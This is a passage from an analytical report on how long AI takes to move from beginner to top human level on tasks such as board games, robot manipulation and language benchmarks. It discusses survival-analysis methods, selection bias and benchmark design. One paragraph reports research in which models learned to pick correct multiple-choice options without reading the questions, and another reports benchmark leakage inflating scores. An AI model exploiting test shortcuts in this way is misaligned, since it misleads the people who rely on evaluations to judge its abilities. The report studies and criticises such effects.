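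The same forecasting group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes a parameter for how quickly AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The group estimated this parameter from data on how fast AI had moved through the human range on a variety of metrics.

The choice had a large effect. In the older model, each doubling of AI's boost to research speed took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings still get shorter in 38 per cent of the simulations. The group attributed most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly research taste improves. Past crossings vary so much that a wide spread of outcomes is reasonable, and few of them involved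 anything like choosing experiments. In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess in units of skill instead of years. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and the guess is that each tenfold increase moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a human profession. The top one in a thousand members of a profession is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so AI would need

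3.1 / 1.2 ≈ 2.6 tenfold increases

to get from one to the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an estimate that three years of normal progress bring three to four such increases. At that rate, the climb would take between 1.9 and 2.6 years. It starts from a working professional, however, and a beginner would be far below that.

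## How do missing and unfinished cases distort the picture?

A task usually gets into the collections because someone kept score, people remembered a match and AI eventually won. Leaving out the crossings that AI has not finished makes the typical crossing look too short. It can also make recent crossings look faster than old ones even if the pace has not changed. The many board games probably make the typical crossing look longer, at least compared with the other tasks on the lists.

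### Which tasks get in

A collection that lists a task only after AI has won leaves out the slowest tasks. Ellis's project shows this on a small scale. Ellis picked five areas to represent different aspects of human thinking and reported on all five. A list of finished crossings would have included only the three where AI had reached superhuman level, which were limit hold'em (18 years), visual art (7 years) and image classification (4 years). The median of those three is 7 years. In summarising text, AI had taken 14 years to reach an average level and had got no further. Counting that case as "more than 14 years" raises the median of the four to at least 10.5 years. The fifth area, dexterity, had no date for AI entering the human range.

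The same filter applies to the 17 finished cases, whose median is 14 years. Adding bridge, at 28 years or more, doesn't change the median, because two of the cases took exactly 14 years. Tasks that nobody listed could change it. Four missing crossings of at least 20 years would raise the median to 19 years, and ten of at least 26 years would raise it to 25.5.

Counting only tasks with a clear score could make the typical duration look shorter or longer than it is. With a score, developers can see at once whether a change helped, and a program can often practise millions of times, so AI probably improves faster on these tasks than on ones that people have to judge by eye. But when people have kept scores for decades, the record includes the weak early results. Chess programs have had tournament ratings since 1967, so their slow climb is on record. When scoring begins with a new benchmark,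 the record may cover only the last part of the climb.

A similar filter affects surveys of what AI can do now. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on industrial, household and navigation tasks. They chose tasks partly for having enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. That is sensible for such a survey, but it excludes any task that no robot has tried.

Famous matches distort the dates as well as the choice of tasks. Newspapers report wins over champions but not over beginners, so the first well-documented game often comes long after AI entered the human range. Counting from that game makes the crossing look too short. In Go, counting from Handtalk's games in 1997 gives 20 years, compared with 30 or more if Fotland's guesses about earlier programs are right. A famous match can also put the end of the crossing too early, as Deep Blue's did in chess,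 or too late, as Logistello's may have done in Othello. Sponsors may also prefer to arrange matches in games that have long been hard for programs, which would bias the sample towards long crossings. It is unclear whether these effects make crossings look shorter or longer overall.

The seven board games lengthen the list's typical crossing. Without them, the median is 6 years. But board games might still have shorter crossings than most of what people do, because a program can play against itself with exact rules and no moving parts, while a robot has to deal with friction, wear and objects that slip.

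Even among board games, the lists favour the ones that AI has won, because a table of "champion years" leaves out games that AI hasn't mastered. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and described the game as one that AI couldn't master.

### Physical manipulation in 2026

Handling objects is the largest unfinished case. Ellis's history begins with WABOT-1, a humanoid robot that Waseda University in Japan built in 1972. It could grip and carry things, and took about 45 seconds per step. By late 2026, robots still could not handle a broad range of everyday objects as well as an ordinary person.

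*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested ten AI models on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots, such as packing a backpack, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. Each model had ten attempts at each task. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its attempts. Expert human operators controlling the same kind of robot remotely succeeded every time. The arms were therefore capable of all 18 tasks, but the models could not control them well enough.

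The average conceals large differences between tasks. One model stacked bowls in seven out of ten attempts, but none of the ten models ever plugged in a charger. Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 42 tasks in simulation. The best model succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time, while the human experts succeeded 76 per cent of the time.

The operators of the real robots each had more than 1,500 hours of practice, so we can learn little from their scores about the bottom of the human range. *RoboDyna* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower human threshold, from a simulated test with moving objects. In one task, the robot must drop a ball into a passing toy train. Twelve people controlling the robot arm with a keyboard succeeded 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the best of three AI models under the same conditions.

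Slow computation explains little of the gap. Letting the objects keep moving while a model worked out its next action changed the average success rates by at most 3 per cent. The people had to use a keyboard, and would presumably have done much better at tasks like catching a ball with their own hands.

Some better-known figures are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of real household tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, where the top team completed 12.4 per cent of the tasks. The tasks are modelled on real chores, but the robots and homes are simulated. On RLBench, another simulated test, the best method reached 89.4 per cent, but neither figure compares robots with people.

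The choice of robot benchmarks may also make progress look better than it is. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five benchmarks, checking, among other things, whether a robot could score well by a shortcut and whether differences between models were statistically significant. LIBERO and CALVIN failed several checks. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 failed fewer, but researchers cited them far less often in recent claims of progress.

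On some narrow tasks, robots are already about as good as human workers. Rivière and Denain report that Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage, works at close to human speed on each operation. Based on interviews with roboticists, they put the reliability of such warehouse robots at over 99 per cent. But Amazon designed the workplace around the robot. Most of the other robots they looked at were three to ten times slower than people, and no robot had come close to assembling flat-pack furniture.

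*Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) describes a robot that folds shirts and places circuit boards in holders at nearly human speed. Its developers chose difficult tasks that existing models could already do. They also asked the person in the comparison to copy the robot's style of movement and keep to a comfortable pace. The result is good evidence about speed on those tasks, but including it in a list of durations would add a case selected for success.

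In table tennis, a robot has come close to the top of the human range. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), its robot Ace beat strong players in April 2025 but could not beat professionals. Between February and April 2026, it won matches against seven of eight professionals, including Miu Hirano, who was once ranked fifth in the world. It won none against the eighth, whose best ranking was 296th. All eight were playing Ace for the first time, which usually helps the machine, and some matches had no outside umpire. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, which would still place it within the human range.

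The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The same article points out that no robot can reliably do the laundry, from sorting the clothes to ironing them. A list of finished crossings in physical skills would include sprinting and omit laundry.

General manipulation can't go on the list even as an unfinished crossing, because nobody has established when robots entered the human range. If the bottom of the range is set low enough, such as at a small child's skill, they may have entered it already, but none of these tests included children. If they haven't, manipulation is still in the phase before the crossing, which has lasted at least 54 years since WABOT-1. In that case, leaving it off the list doesn't affect estimates of how long AI stays within the human range once it gets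 there. But nobody can use those estimates to predict how soon AI will overtake people at a task it can't yet do at a beginner's level.

### Three kinds of censored case

Medical researchers often have to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of the study. The same methods work for crossings with missing dates. VSNi, which publishes the statistics program Genstat, describes each duration by a lower and an upper limit. The limits are equal if the duration is known exactly, and there is no upper limit if the event had not happened when observation stopped. A crossing time can be uncertain in three ways:

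- **AI has not reached the exit.** The crossing in bridge has lasted at least 28 years so far and has no upper limit.
- **AI entered before the first record.** In diabetic retinopathy, the records begin just below expert level, so going from a beginner's level to an expert's took more than the recorded 20 years.
- **The dates are known only within an interval.** In Go, the crossing took between 30 and 49 years if Fotland's guesses are right.

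Dropping an "at least" case usually removes a long crossing, which makes the typical crossing seem too short. Treating the lower limit as the exact duration has the same effect.

### Three medians from the same six cases

The following six durations are mostly AI Impacts' published ones, with the limits that its dates imply.

| Task | Crossing time in years | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3 | Treated as exact |
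| Limit hold'em | 18 | Treated as exact |
| StarCraft | At least 21 | Exit not reached |
| Go | 30 to 49 | Between two limits |
| Checkers | 33 to 43 | Between two limits |
| Chess | 49 | Treated as exact |

The simplest method is to ignore the words "at least" and use the lower limits. The durations are then 3, 18, 21, 30, 33 and 49 years, and the median is halfway between the third and fourth:

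(21 + 30) / 2 = 25.5 years.

This is the lowest median that the six cases allow, because it uses the shortest possible durations for StarCraft, Go and checkers. The highest is 46 years, which assumes 43 years for checkers, 49 for Go and 49 or more for StarCraft.

**The Kaplan–Meier method** estimates the share of crossings that last longer than any given time. As *Kaplan-Meier Estimator* explains, it is the standard method for cases that may have no upper limit, and it works by multiplying a series of conditional probabilities:

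S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), taken over all tᵢ ≤ t.

Here S(t) is the share of crossings longer than t years, and each tᵢ is a duration at which at least one crossing finished. The number that finished at that point is dᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it. Suppose a compiler enters StarCraft, Go and checkers as "at least" 21, 30 and 33 years. The calculation then goes as follows:

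1. At 3 years, one of the six crossings finishes, so S = 5/6, or 0.83.
2. At 18 years, one of the remaining five finishes, so S = 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3, or 0.67.
3. At 21, 30 and 33 years, StarCraft, Go and checkers leave the calculation unfinished. S stays at 0.67, but only chess is still under observation.
4. At 49 years, the one remaining crossing finishes, so S = 0.67 × 0 = 0.

The estimated median is 49 years, the first duration at which S is one half or less. It depends entirely on chess, and would be 80 years if chess had taken 80.

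But 49 is too high even for these six cases, whose median can't be above 46. The formula is sound, but the compiler entered the data incorrectly. Entering checkers as "at least 33" leaves out that its crossing had finished by year 43. The compiler left out Go's upper limit in the same way.

**Turnbull's method** keeps both limits. It first sorts all the lower and upper limits together. Wherever a lower limit comes immediately before an upper limit, the stretch between them is an "innermost interval". *Supplemental documentation for hpstat turnbull command* explains that Turnbull showed the estimated curve changes only within these intervals, so they are the only places where the estimate can put any probability. This example has four: 3 years, 18 years, 33 to 43 years, and 49 years.

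The next step is to find the probabilities that make the data most likely. One way is to start with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four places. Each of the six cases then has a weight of 1/6, which it divides among the places that its limits allow, in proportion to their current probabilities:

- ImageNet puts its whole weight on 3 years, and hold'em puts its weight on 18.
- Checkers puts its weight on 33 to 43 years, and chess puts its weight on 49.
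- StarCraft and Go could each be in either of the last two places, so each puts 1/12 on 33 to 43 years and 1/12 on 49.

The new probabilities are 1/6 for 3 years, 1/6 for 18 years, 1/3 for 33 to 43 years and 1/3 for 49 years. Repeating the step doesn't change them, so the calculation is finished. Two thirds of crossings last longer than 18 years and one third last longer than 43, so the median is somewhere between 33 and 43 years, but this method can't narrow it further.

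Turnbull's method makes the best use of these records, but its range of 33 to 43 years for the median is simply the range for checkers, not a margin of error. A stricter reading of the records gives 1 to 9 years for ImageNet, 10 to 18 for hold'em, at least 20 for StarCraft, 18 to 49 for Go, 30 to 45 for checkers and 36 to 51 for chess. Turnbull's method then puts the median between 36 and 45 years, a slightly narrower range even though the records are less certain.

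StarCraft shows another weakness of the method. The length of its crossing can only be estimated by assuming that it will last about as long as those in checkers or chess, which means at least 33 years from 1998. On that assumption, AI would surpass the best players in 2031 at the earliest, although some program may already be better than them.

There are also far too few cases. Suppose the six were a random sample of all tasks. The chance that all six would fall on the same side of the true median is

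2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3 per cent.

So a range that is right about 97 per cent of the time has to run from the shortest case, 3 years, to the longest, at least 49 years.

The six cases are not a random sample, and they don't measure the same thing. The ImageNet and hold'em figures cover only part of the human range, so both should also count as "at least" cases for a crossing from beginner to best human. Treating them that way still gives a median between 33 and 43 years, but only because checkers, Go and chess are then the only cases with an upper limit, which makes the median an estimate for board games.

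### How a cut-off date makes recent crossings look short

Suppose crossings always take 5, 15, 25 or 35 years, in equal shares, and this never changes. A compiler at the end of 2026 lists the finished ones and sorts them by the year they began:

| Year begun | Years available by 2026 | Durations on the list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 |
| 1995 | 31 | 5, 15, 25 | 15 |
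| 2005 | 21 | 5, 15 | 10 |
| 2015 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

The average crossing time falls from 20 years to 5, even though AI is no faster than before, because the longer crossings that began recently have not had time to finish.

The same thing can happen in the real collections. The two shortest of the 17 cases, the GPQA science questions and the Mathematical Olympiad, began in 2023 and 2024 and took about a year each. A crossing that began in 2023 could be on a list of finished crossings by 2026 only if it took three years or less. The most recent cases on such a list would therefore be short even if AI had not become faster, though it may well have.

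Including the unfinished cases removes the false trend. Suppose four crossings began in 2005, one of each length. Two finished after 5 and 15 years, and the other two are still unfinished after 21. The Kaplan–Meier method gives S = 3/4 after 5 years and 1/2 after 15, the same values as for the four that began in 1960. For the four that began in 2015, S is still 3/4 after 11 years, so the method correctly gives the median only as more than 11 years.

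A simpler check is to compare the share of crossings that finish within a fixed time. In this example, a quarter finish within ten years whether they began in 1960 or 2015. But the compiler has to know how many crossings began, including those nobody wrote about.

Adding a few tasks on which AI is obviously stuck would not solve the problem, because it creates the opposite error. If equal numbers of the four kinds begin every year, a 35-year crossing is seven times as likely as a 5-year one to be under way on any given day. The crossings under way would have an average total length of

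(5² + 15² + 25² + 35²) / (5 + 15 + 25 + 35) ≈ 26 years,

even though the average for all crossings is 20.

### What a collection has to record

To avoid these errors, compilers need to choose the tasks before they know the outcome and keep every one on the list. For example, the designer of a challenge for humanoid robots set tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, which he expected to require a sense of touch. Robots met the challenge within months, and in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers. Because he had published the tasks in advance, nobody can object that he picked them because robots were good at them.

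Compilers also have to decide in advance what counts as matching human skill. Rivière and Denain put the average reliability of one company's robots on these tasks at around 52 per cent, and found that its robot was about five times slower than a person at using a key. The robots had done the tasks, but a compiler who required human speed and reliability would record the crossing as unfinished.

For each task, the record should contain:

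- the date when the task joined the list, and the reason for choosing it;
- the levels at the bottom and top of the human range, fixed before any results come in;
- the earliest and latest possible dates for entry and exit;
- the date and result of the most recent test, even if AI scored zero;
- for a task without recent results, whether developers tried and failed or stopped trying.

The record for bridge, for example, should mention that the computer championship's website lists no event after 2019, because programs may have failed to beat champions partly for lack of attempts. The record for checkers would have needed a similar note for the decades when researchers neglected the game.

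The reason for a gap matters because the Kaplan–Meier and Turnbull methods assume that crossings that are no longer tracked would have continued much like the others. If researchers tend to abandon the hardest tasks, that assumption is false, and both methods will underestimate how long a typical crossing takes. If they abandon tasks for lack of funding, as may have happened with bridge, the missing crossings could take many calendar years but need only a few years of effort.

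## How does the design of a benchmark change the apparent crossing time?

Two benchmarks can give crossing times that differ by years even if AI improves at the same pace on both. Benchmark developers decide how hard the questions are, which ones to discard, whose score counts as human and what counts as a correct answer. Each decision can change the date at which AI seems to enter or leave the human range. This matters most when reading a widely reproduced chart in which the lines showing AI's rise to human level are steeper for newer benchmarks.

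### The steepening chart

Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew the first version of the chart in 2021 to introduce Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that people keep updating. A 2022 article in *Science* used it to illustrate accelerating progress. In 2023, Kiela and three colleagues published an updated version at Contextual AI that included more recent tests for language models.

The chart puts every benchmark on one scale with the formula

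scaled score = (score − human) / |start − human|,

where "start" is the best AI result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore begins at −1 and reaches human level at 0. The formula removes the size of the original gap, so a benchmark launched 50 points below people looks the same on its first day as one launched 10 points below.

Suppose people score 90 on a set of questions and AI improves by 10 points a year. If the benchmark launches when AI scores 40, AI needs five years to reach parity, and on a chart where the starting gap counts as 1, its line rises by 0.2 a year. If the benchmark launches when AI scores 80, AI needs one year, and the line is five times as steep. If both benchmarks used the same questions, the second would launch four years after the first, and AI would reach 90 on both on the same day. The second line is steeper because the benchmark launched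 later, when the gap was smaller, even though AI improved at the same rate throughout.

Percentage points are a crude unit, since going from 80 to 90 per cent halves the number of mistakes, while going from 40 to 50 removes only a sixth of them. In Elo points, as used for ImageNet, the distance from 40 to 90 per cent is about 452 points and the distance from 80 to 90 is about 141. If progress were constant in Elo points, the later launch would still make the line about three times as steep.

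### How far ahead developers aim

A benchmark is of little use to researchers if every model gets full marks or every model gets zero. Benchmark developers therefore tend to set tasks somewhat beyond what AI can do at the time, and the time to parity partly measures how far beyond AI's abilities those tasks were.

Machine scores on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tasks, started too close to human scores, and Contextual AI counts the benchmark as saturated within a year. Its successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), selected eight tasks with a large difference between human and machine scores. At launch, BERT, a well-known type of language model, was still nearly 20 points behind people. At 10 points a year, models would close a 20-point gap in two years. If *SuperGLUE* had required a 40-point gap, closing it would have taken four. HellaSwag, a 2019 test in which models pick the likeliest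 continuation of a short text, lasted a little longer, but Contextual AI described it as "basically solved" by 2023.

The gap between AI and human scores at a benchmark's launch still varies widely. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, on which the best of six models scored 10.6 per cent and people averaged 96.1 per cent. Four months later, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy everyday questions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model answered 97.8 per cent of them correctly on a single try, while four human raters averaged 90.8 per cent. On those figures, AI was above human level at launch, and the formula would start its line at +1.

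### Questions that AI has already failed

Some developers go further and discard every question that AI can answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed problems to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The organisers tried each problem on leading models and rejected it if a model got it right (University of Sydney, 2026). The low scores at launch in early 2025 were therefore partly a result of this selection.

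An invented example shows how such a filter changes a crossing time. A developer writes 1,000 questions. Beginners get 50 per cent right and the best people get 90 per cent. The current model gets 60 per cent and improves by 10 points a year. The developer keeps only the 400 questions the model got wrong. The example assumes that later models still correctly answer every question this model got right, and that people find the 400 no harder than the rest.

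| | All 1,000 questions | The 400 kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score at launch | 60 | 0 |
| AI's gain per year | 10 points | 25 points |
| AI passes beginners | 1 year before launch | 2 years after launch |
| AI passes the best people | 3 years after launch | 3.6 years after launch |
| Crossing time | 4 years | 1.6 years |

The filter delays both dates, but the entry date far more, because it removes the questions on which AI was already as good as a beginner. A reader of the filtered scores would think AI had gone from worse than a beginner to superhuman in under four years.

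Luck adds to the effect. A model may fail a question it usually answers correctly, and the question then survives the filter. When someone tests the same model again, its score goes up although the model has not changed. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, kept a question only if at least one of five models made at least one mistake on it in four tries. If each model had a 95 per cent chance of answering correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, there would still be a

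1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

chance of at least one mistake somewhere in those 20 tries. Such a filter lets through many questions that models nearly always get right, which helps explain why the best scores were so high at launch.

Filtering can also delay the parity date indefinitely, because if developers keep replacing the questions AI can answer, AI may never reach a human-level score, however good it becomes. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and expects the winning entries to shape later versions of the exam. Contextual AI noted in 2023 that the Dynabench datasets, also built from models' mistakes, were still far from solved.

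### Guessing, wrong answer keys and leaks

Multiple-choice tests give marks for guessing, but this matters less on Kiela's chart than one might expect. With four options, a test-taker who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores

0.25 + 0.75k.

If people and models both guess in this way, the 0.25 cancels out in the subtractions in Kiela's formula and the 0.75 cancels out in the division, so the line and the parity date do not change. The entry date is less reliable, because beginners who know almost nothing about the subject score about 25 per cent, and so does a program that picks options at random.

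Models can also exploit a test's format in ways people don't. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites research in which models learned to choose the right option on some tests without reading the question. This shortcut raises only the models' scores, so they appear to match people earlier than they really do.

Errors in the answer key, by contrast, usually delay the apparent crossing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close check of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score about 84 per cent on these questions. If a compiler assumed that experts would score 90 per cent, no model could reach parity by answering correctly. If experts sat the same test with the same faulty key, their score would fall too, and the parity date would move much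 less. The 99 questions were all text-only problems that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

A leak makes parity look too early. Suppose half the questions have appeared in a model's training data with their answers, and the model remembers them all. If it would otherwise score 80 per cent, it now scores

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 90 per cent.

In the example with 10 points of progress a year, it reaches human level a year early. Large-scale leaks do happen. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

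Both kinds of error can affect the same benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues mention OpenAI's audit of the software test SWE-bench Verified, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. This held scores down. Scores also increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the relevant code in training, which pushed them up. Correcting the parity date requires knowing the size of both effects.

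### Whose score is the human baseline?

The choice of people to compare AI with can matter more than any other part of the design. On MMLU, non-specialists scored 34.5 per cent and experts an estimated 89.8, and both figures have served as the "human" score. At 10 points a year, AI would take more than five years to go from the lower score to the higher.

The way developers combine people's answers matters too. Suppose three people each have an 80 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the baseline is their average score, it is 80 per cent. If it is the majority answer, it is

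0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90 per cent.

Parity would then come about a year later, with the same three people giving the same answers. A majority vote is a sensible way to find out what a careful group can do, but a compiler should label the result as a group score, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did with its committee tiers.

Human baselines often come from small groups. The baseline for the 85 visual puzzles comes from three participants, who scored 94.1, 96.5 and 97.6 per cent. The choice between the weakest and the strongest of them makes no difference while models score around 10 per cent, but it could decide whether AI counts as having passed people once models reach the nineties.

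Developers can also select questions that suit people. For every main question in Humanity's First Exam, at least three of the four raters answered correctly, and Kelly and colleagues required the questions to be easy for people without specialist knowledge. The raters' average of 90.8 per cent is therefore probably higher than it would have been on everyday questions picked at random. When a benchmark favours questions that AI has failed and people have passed, it lowers AI's score and raises people's, which widens the gap at launch.

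Researchers have complained about these practices for years. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined language-understanding benchmarks, including the kind in GLUE and SuperGLUE, and concluded that claims of superhuman performance had no sound basis. Some of the comparisons favoured the machines, and others were simply unfair. It also concluded that nobody had shown people to be better, which would also have required a properly run comparison. Parity dates from that period may be right, but the published scores can't establish them.

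The problem remained in 2025, when Wei and colleagues argued in a review that human baselines need more rigour and openness, and provided a checklist for reporting them. Akhtar and colleagues cite the review for their claim that baselines are often missing, measured inconsistently or impossible to collect in full.

### One try or sixteen

Whether a benchmark shows AI at human level can depend on the scoring rule. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one main question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. Faisal explains that under the strictest rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

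Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored the same answers in several ways. These are the results for the five best:

| Rule | Five best models | Compared with the raters' 90.8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in four tries | 100 per cent | Above |
| One try | 96 to 98 per cent | Above |
| All 16 answers correct | 85.8 per cent on average | Below |

A compiler using either of the first two rules would date parity to November 2026 at the latest. One using the third would conclude that the leading models, on average, had not reached it. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4 per cent of the families, and the fifth-best passed 80.5 per cent. The rule matters even more for weaker models. The lowest scorer passed 18.6 per cent of families under the strict rule, 80.1 percentage points less than under the most generous one.

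The last row of the table is not a fair comparison, however, because the raters answered each question once. If a person has a 90.8 per cent chance on each question and makes mistakes at random, the chance of getting four different questions right is

0.908⁴ ≈ 68 per cent,

and the chance of getting 16 answers right is about 21 per cent. Real people would probably do better than that, since someone who understands a question will tend to get it right every time. But a strict parity date needs strict human scores, and 90.8 per cent isn't one.

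The same arithmetic says something about the models' mistakes. If Astra's were random, a 97.8 per cent chance on each answer would let it pass

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70 per cent

of the families. It passed 92.4 per cent, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families that it finds hard. That makes the result more useful than a measure of random slips would be, because it points to things the model can't reliably do. About 73 per cent of all the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something was in a picture.

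The mixture of questions therefore also affects the result. Of the 544 questions, 316 (58 per cent) include pictures. If Kelly and colleagues had used only text questions, the same models would presumably have scored higher and reached any given human score sooner.

A strict rule is reasonable for work that has to go right every time, and a lenient one for problems where someone can check the answer and try again. A crossing time needs the same rule at its start and its end, as with METR's success rates.

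### Saturation is a different event

People often treat the saturation of a benchmark as the moment AI reached human level, and Contextual AI uses the word that way. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation using only models' scores. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level any model has reached, that chance could explain the differences.

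To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test with n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the five models' scores are nearly level and close to 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2 per cent and the fifth-best 98.2. The uncertainty in the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, which gives an R of about 0.30 and an index of about 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues classed an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation.

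They collected benchmarks mainly from 61 reports by major AI developers, checked that each was in regular use, and added others to cover more languages and formats. The final set had 60 benchmarks, all text-based, and 29 of them had high or very high saturation.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how the uncertainty of a test score is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. With the usual formula, the uncertainty on MATH-500 would be about 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which they class as low. When they tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from least to most saturated changed little, but 82 per cent of the benchmarks moved to another of the five categories. The ranking is therefore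 more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

A high index also does not mean that AI has mastered the task. LiveBench, whose developers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 although the leading models scored only about 79 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the scores of better models may spread out again later, but LiveBench is still among the 29.

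AI can pass people well before a benchmark saturates. On GPQA Diamond, AI had passed the better of the two expert groups by December 2024, and the best score rose by another seven points over the next two years. Models' scores can also cluster far below human scores, as they did on the 85 visual puzzles, where all six models scored 10.6 per cent or less. Using saturation dates as exit dates would therefore put the exit too late on GPQA Diamond and far too early on the puzzles.

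### What makes a benchmark last?

A benchmark's age and number of questions were the factors most consistently linked with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those over five years old. That difference alone is not statistically significant, but age was still linked with saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the factors together. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the uncertainty and so give more weight to the same difference between two models.

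Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age. Two of them, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, were still unsaturated after years of use. But the benchmarks written by crowd workers were older on average, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the writers from the effect of time. Expert questions may also last longer because they start out harder, which leaves models further from saturation at launch.

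Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. The finding fits the idea that developers can learn to do well on a type of question without seeing the actual questions, though it doesn't show that leaks are harmless. Whether models had to choose from a list of answers or write their own also made no clear difference. The evidence for this is better, with 28 benchmarks of one kind and 31 of the other.

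### Does any of the steepening survive?

Some of the steepening is probably real. In 2023, Contextual AI plotted the new lines over the old ones and found that the time from introducing a benchmark to solving it was still very different from what it had been before the recent boom. This comparison uses the same chart and formula, so it doesn't resolve the objection about launch gaps. But Contextual AI thought one change in design had made the later lines slightly less steep. Researchers used to train a model on a benchmark's own practice examples before testing it, but after GPT-3 they increasingly gave models only a few examples or none, which made the tests harder.

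One way to allow for the launch gap is to calculate how fast scores rose, in Elo points, instead of how long AI took to reach people. Three benchmarks with well-dated scores give these results:

| Benchmark | Period | Best score, per cent | Elo points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2010 to 2015 | 71.8 to 96.4 | 409 | About 80 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | May 2018 to June 2019 | 62 to 90 | 297 | About 270 |
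| GPQA | November 2023 to December 2024 | 39 to 87.7 | 419 | About 390 |

AI had almost the same gap to close on ImageNet and GPQA but took five years on the first and 13 months on the second, so a smaller gap at launch can't explain the difference. Possible explanations are that the tasks are very different, that the number of researchers and the computing power behind them grew enormously between 2010 and 2024, and that AI's rise on GPQA is one of the fastest on record. A fair comparison would also need to include benchmarks from each period on which AI improved slowly.

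The ages in Akhtar and colleagues' sample point the same way. Suppose benchmarks had always saturated at one steady rate. If 43 per cent do so within two years, then about

1 − 0.571^(60/24) ≈ 75 per cent

should do so within five. The actual share among those over five years old was 54.5 per cent, so the newer ones seem to have saturated faster. But developers may have launched the newer ones closer to the limit, and the older ones that companies still report may be those that happened to last. The groups are also small.

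Better evidence would come from a single, unchanging exam with questions ranging from very easy to very hard, written before anyone tried them on a model and kept private afterwards. Researchers would run each year's leading model on it under one scoring rule and give the same exam to beginners and experts. If the steepening comes only from launch gaps, the models would gain about the same number of Elo points every year. If AI has really sped up, the yearly gains would grow, and models would take less time to go from overtaking beginners to overtaking experts in skills that AI began to acquire later.

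Testing old models is difficult because many of them can't follow modern instructions and would lose marks for the form of their answers. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing benchmarks from different years that had similar gaps between AI and human scores at launch, similar rules for choosing questions and the same kind of human baseline. They would have to include benchmarks AI has not yet solved. If AI closed a 400-point gap in five years on most benchmarks from the early 2010s and in one year on most from the early 2020s, test design would no longer plausibly explain the faster crossing.

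## Has the crossing become shorter over the decades?

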